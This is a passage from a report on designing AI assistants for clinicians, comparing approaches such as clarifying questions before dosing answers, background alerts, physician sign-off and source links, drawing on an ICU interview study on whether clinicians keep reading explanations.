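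A developer could handle that case by making the assistant ask about earlier results whenever a dose depends on kidney function. Asking "What was his creatinine yesterday?" would probably have prevented the mistake, and the question takes a few seconds to answer. A fixed rule like this is less elegant than a model that detects when it lacks information, but it is easier to test.

Each question the assistant asks still takes the doctor time. If answering one takes 20 seconds, the doctor in the earlier illustration could check only 67% of answers, down from 80%, before the assistant became slower than a reference search. Several questions in a row would bring back the problem that helped keep MYCIN out of clinical use. An assistant linked to the health record could avoid much of this delay by looking up the information itself and asking only for what the record doesn't contain.

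Lange argues that the system should show its uncertainty so that clinicians don't have to constantly second-guess it. He is wary of using one AI to check another, because they could end up "cross-checking hallucinations". The later trial by the Lahore group gives some reason to disagree, since physicians did better when they saw ratings based on three other models. The approaches are compatible, though, because a question can bring in a fact that none of the models had, and a second model can catch an error in how the first one used the facts.

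As for responsibility, a recorded question shows that the developer took reasonable care. If the doctor hurries and answers it wrongly, the record will show that too, giving the developer a stronger case for blaming the doctor.

### Do clinicians keep reading explanations?

Several of these designs rely on clinicians reading something extra, such as a critique, the reason for an alert or a linked passage, which they may read less as they get used to the tool. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units in 2024. The researchers showed them a tool that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists the three factors that contributed most to the prediction.

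The researchers concluded that explanations matter most when a clinician is deciding whether to trust a new tool. With experience, clinicians rely more on whether its predictions have been right. Explanations were also more valuable to junior staff and in complicated cases. Most participants were not troubled when two methods produced different sets of factors for the same patient. A senior nurse would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great" and check what was wrong with the patient.

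After a few months of using an intensive care alert, staff have good reason to trust it or ignore it, because a nurse can examine the patient straight away and everyone knows within hours whether the warning was right. A doctor who asks a chat-format assistant about a dose may never learn that the answer was wrong. If the dose damages the patient's hearing, for example, the doctor may not make the connection, because hearing loss can have other causes and the patient may go home before anyone notices. Trust could then grow because nothing seemed to go wrong. Similarly, one of the senior doctors would use the tool to decide which patients to see first, but added, "I do not trust it to tell me what dose of drug to use".

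The finding about experience is tentative. Rahman and colleagues interviewed each participant only once, and none had used AI-based decision support at work, so the participants were mostly predicting how their trust would develop. The AI's predictions in the examples were also always correct, so the clinicians never had to decide how to respond to a wrong warning that came with a good explanation.

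If the prediction is right, designs that depend on voluntary reading will protect new users more than experienced ones. Clinicians may click on links in their first week but seldom after a year. A red box or a compulsory question would still appear then, although clinicians can also learn to dismiss those without reading them.

### How the designs compare

In the table, "measured" means that a study discussed above tested the effect, and "argued" means that the point rests on reasoning. Every entry in the column on responsibility is "argued" because the trials did not test who would be held responsible.

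| Design | Time | Responsibility | Unverified answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor answers first | Measured: 57 seconds slower per case than seeing the AI's answer first, not significant | Argued: records the doctor's own reasoning, but also every disagreement | Measured: scores rose 6.8 points on vignettes. Argued: protects against wrong advice |
| Background alerts | Measured: 3.4 minutes longer per visit in one study, no difference in the median in a later trial | Argued: the clinician decides, but a dismissed warning stays on record | Measured: 13% fewer treatment errors with active management, no significant change in treatment failure |
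| Physician approves later | Measured with actors: about 40% less physician time than in an earlier study | Argued: stays with a physician who has not met the patient | Measured with actors: edits failed to improve the diagnosis in 93% of scenarios |
| Links to source passages | Argued: makes the first step of checking faster | Argued: shows the basis for a decision, and whether the doctor looked at it | Argued: exposes false citations, but not advice that doesn't suit the patient |
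| Questions before answers | Argued: adds time for each question | Argued: shows what the doctor was asked and replied | Measured on test cases: clarifying questions rose from 7.8% to 97.3%. Argued: clinicians make fewer errors |
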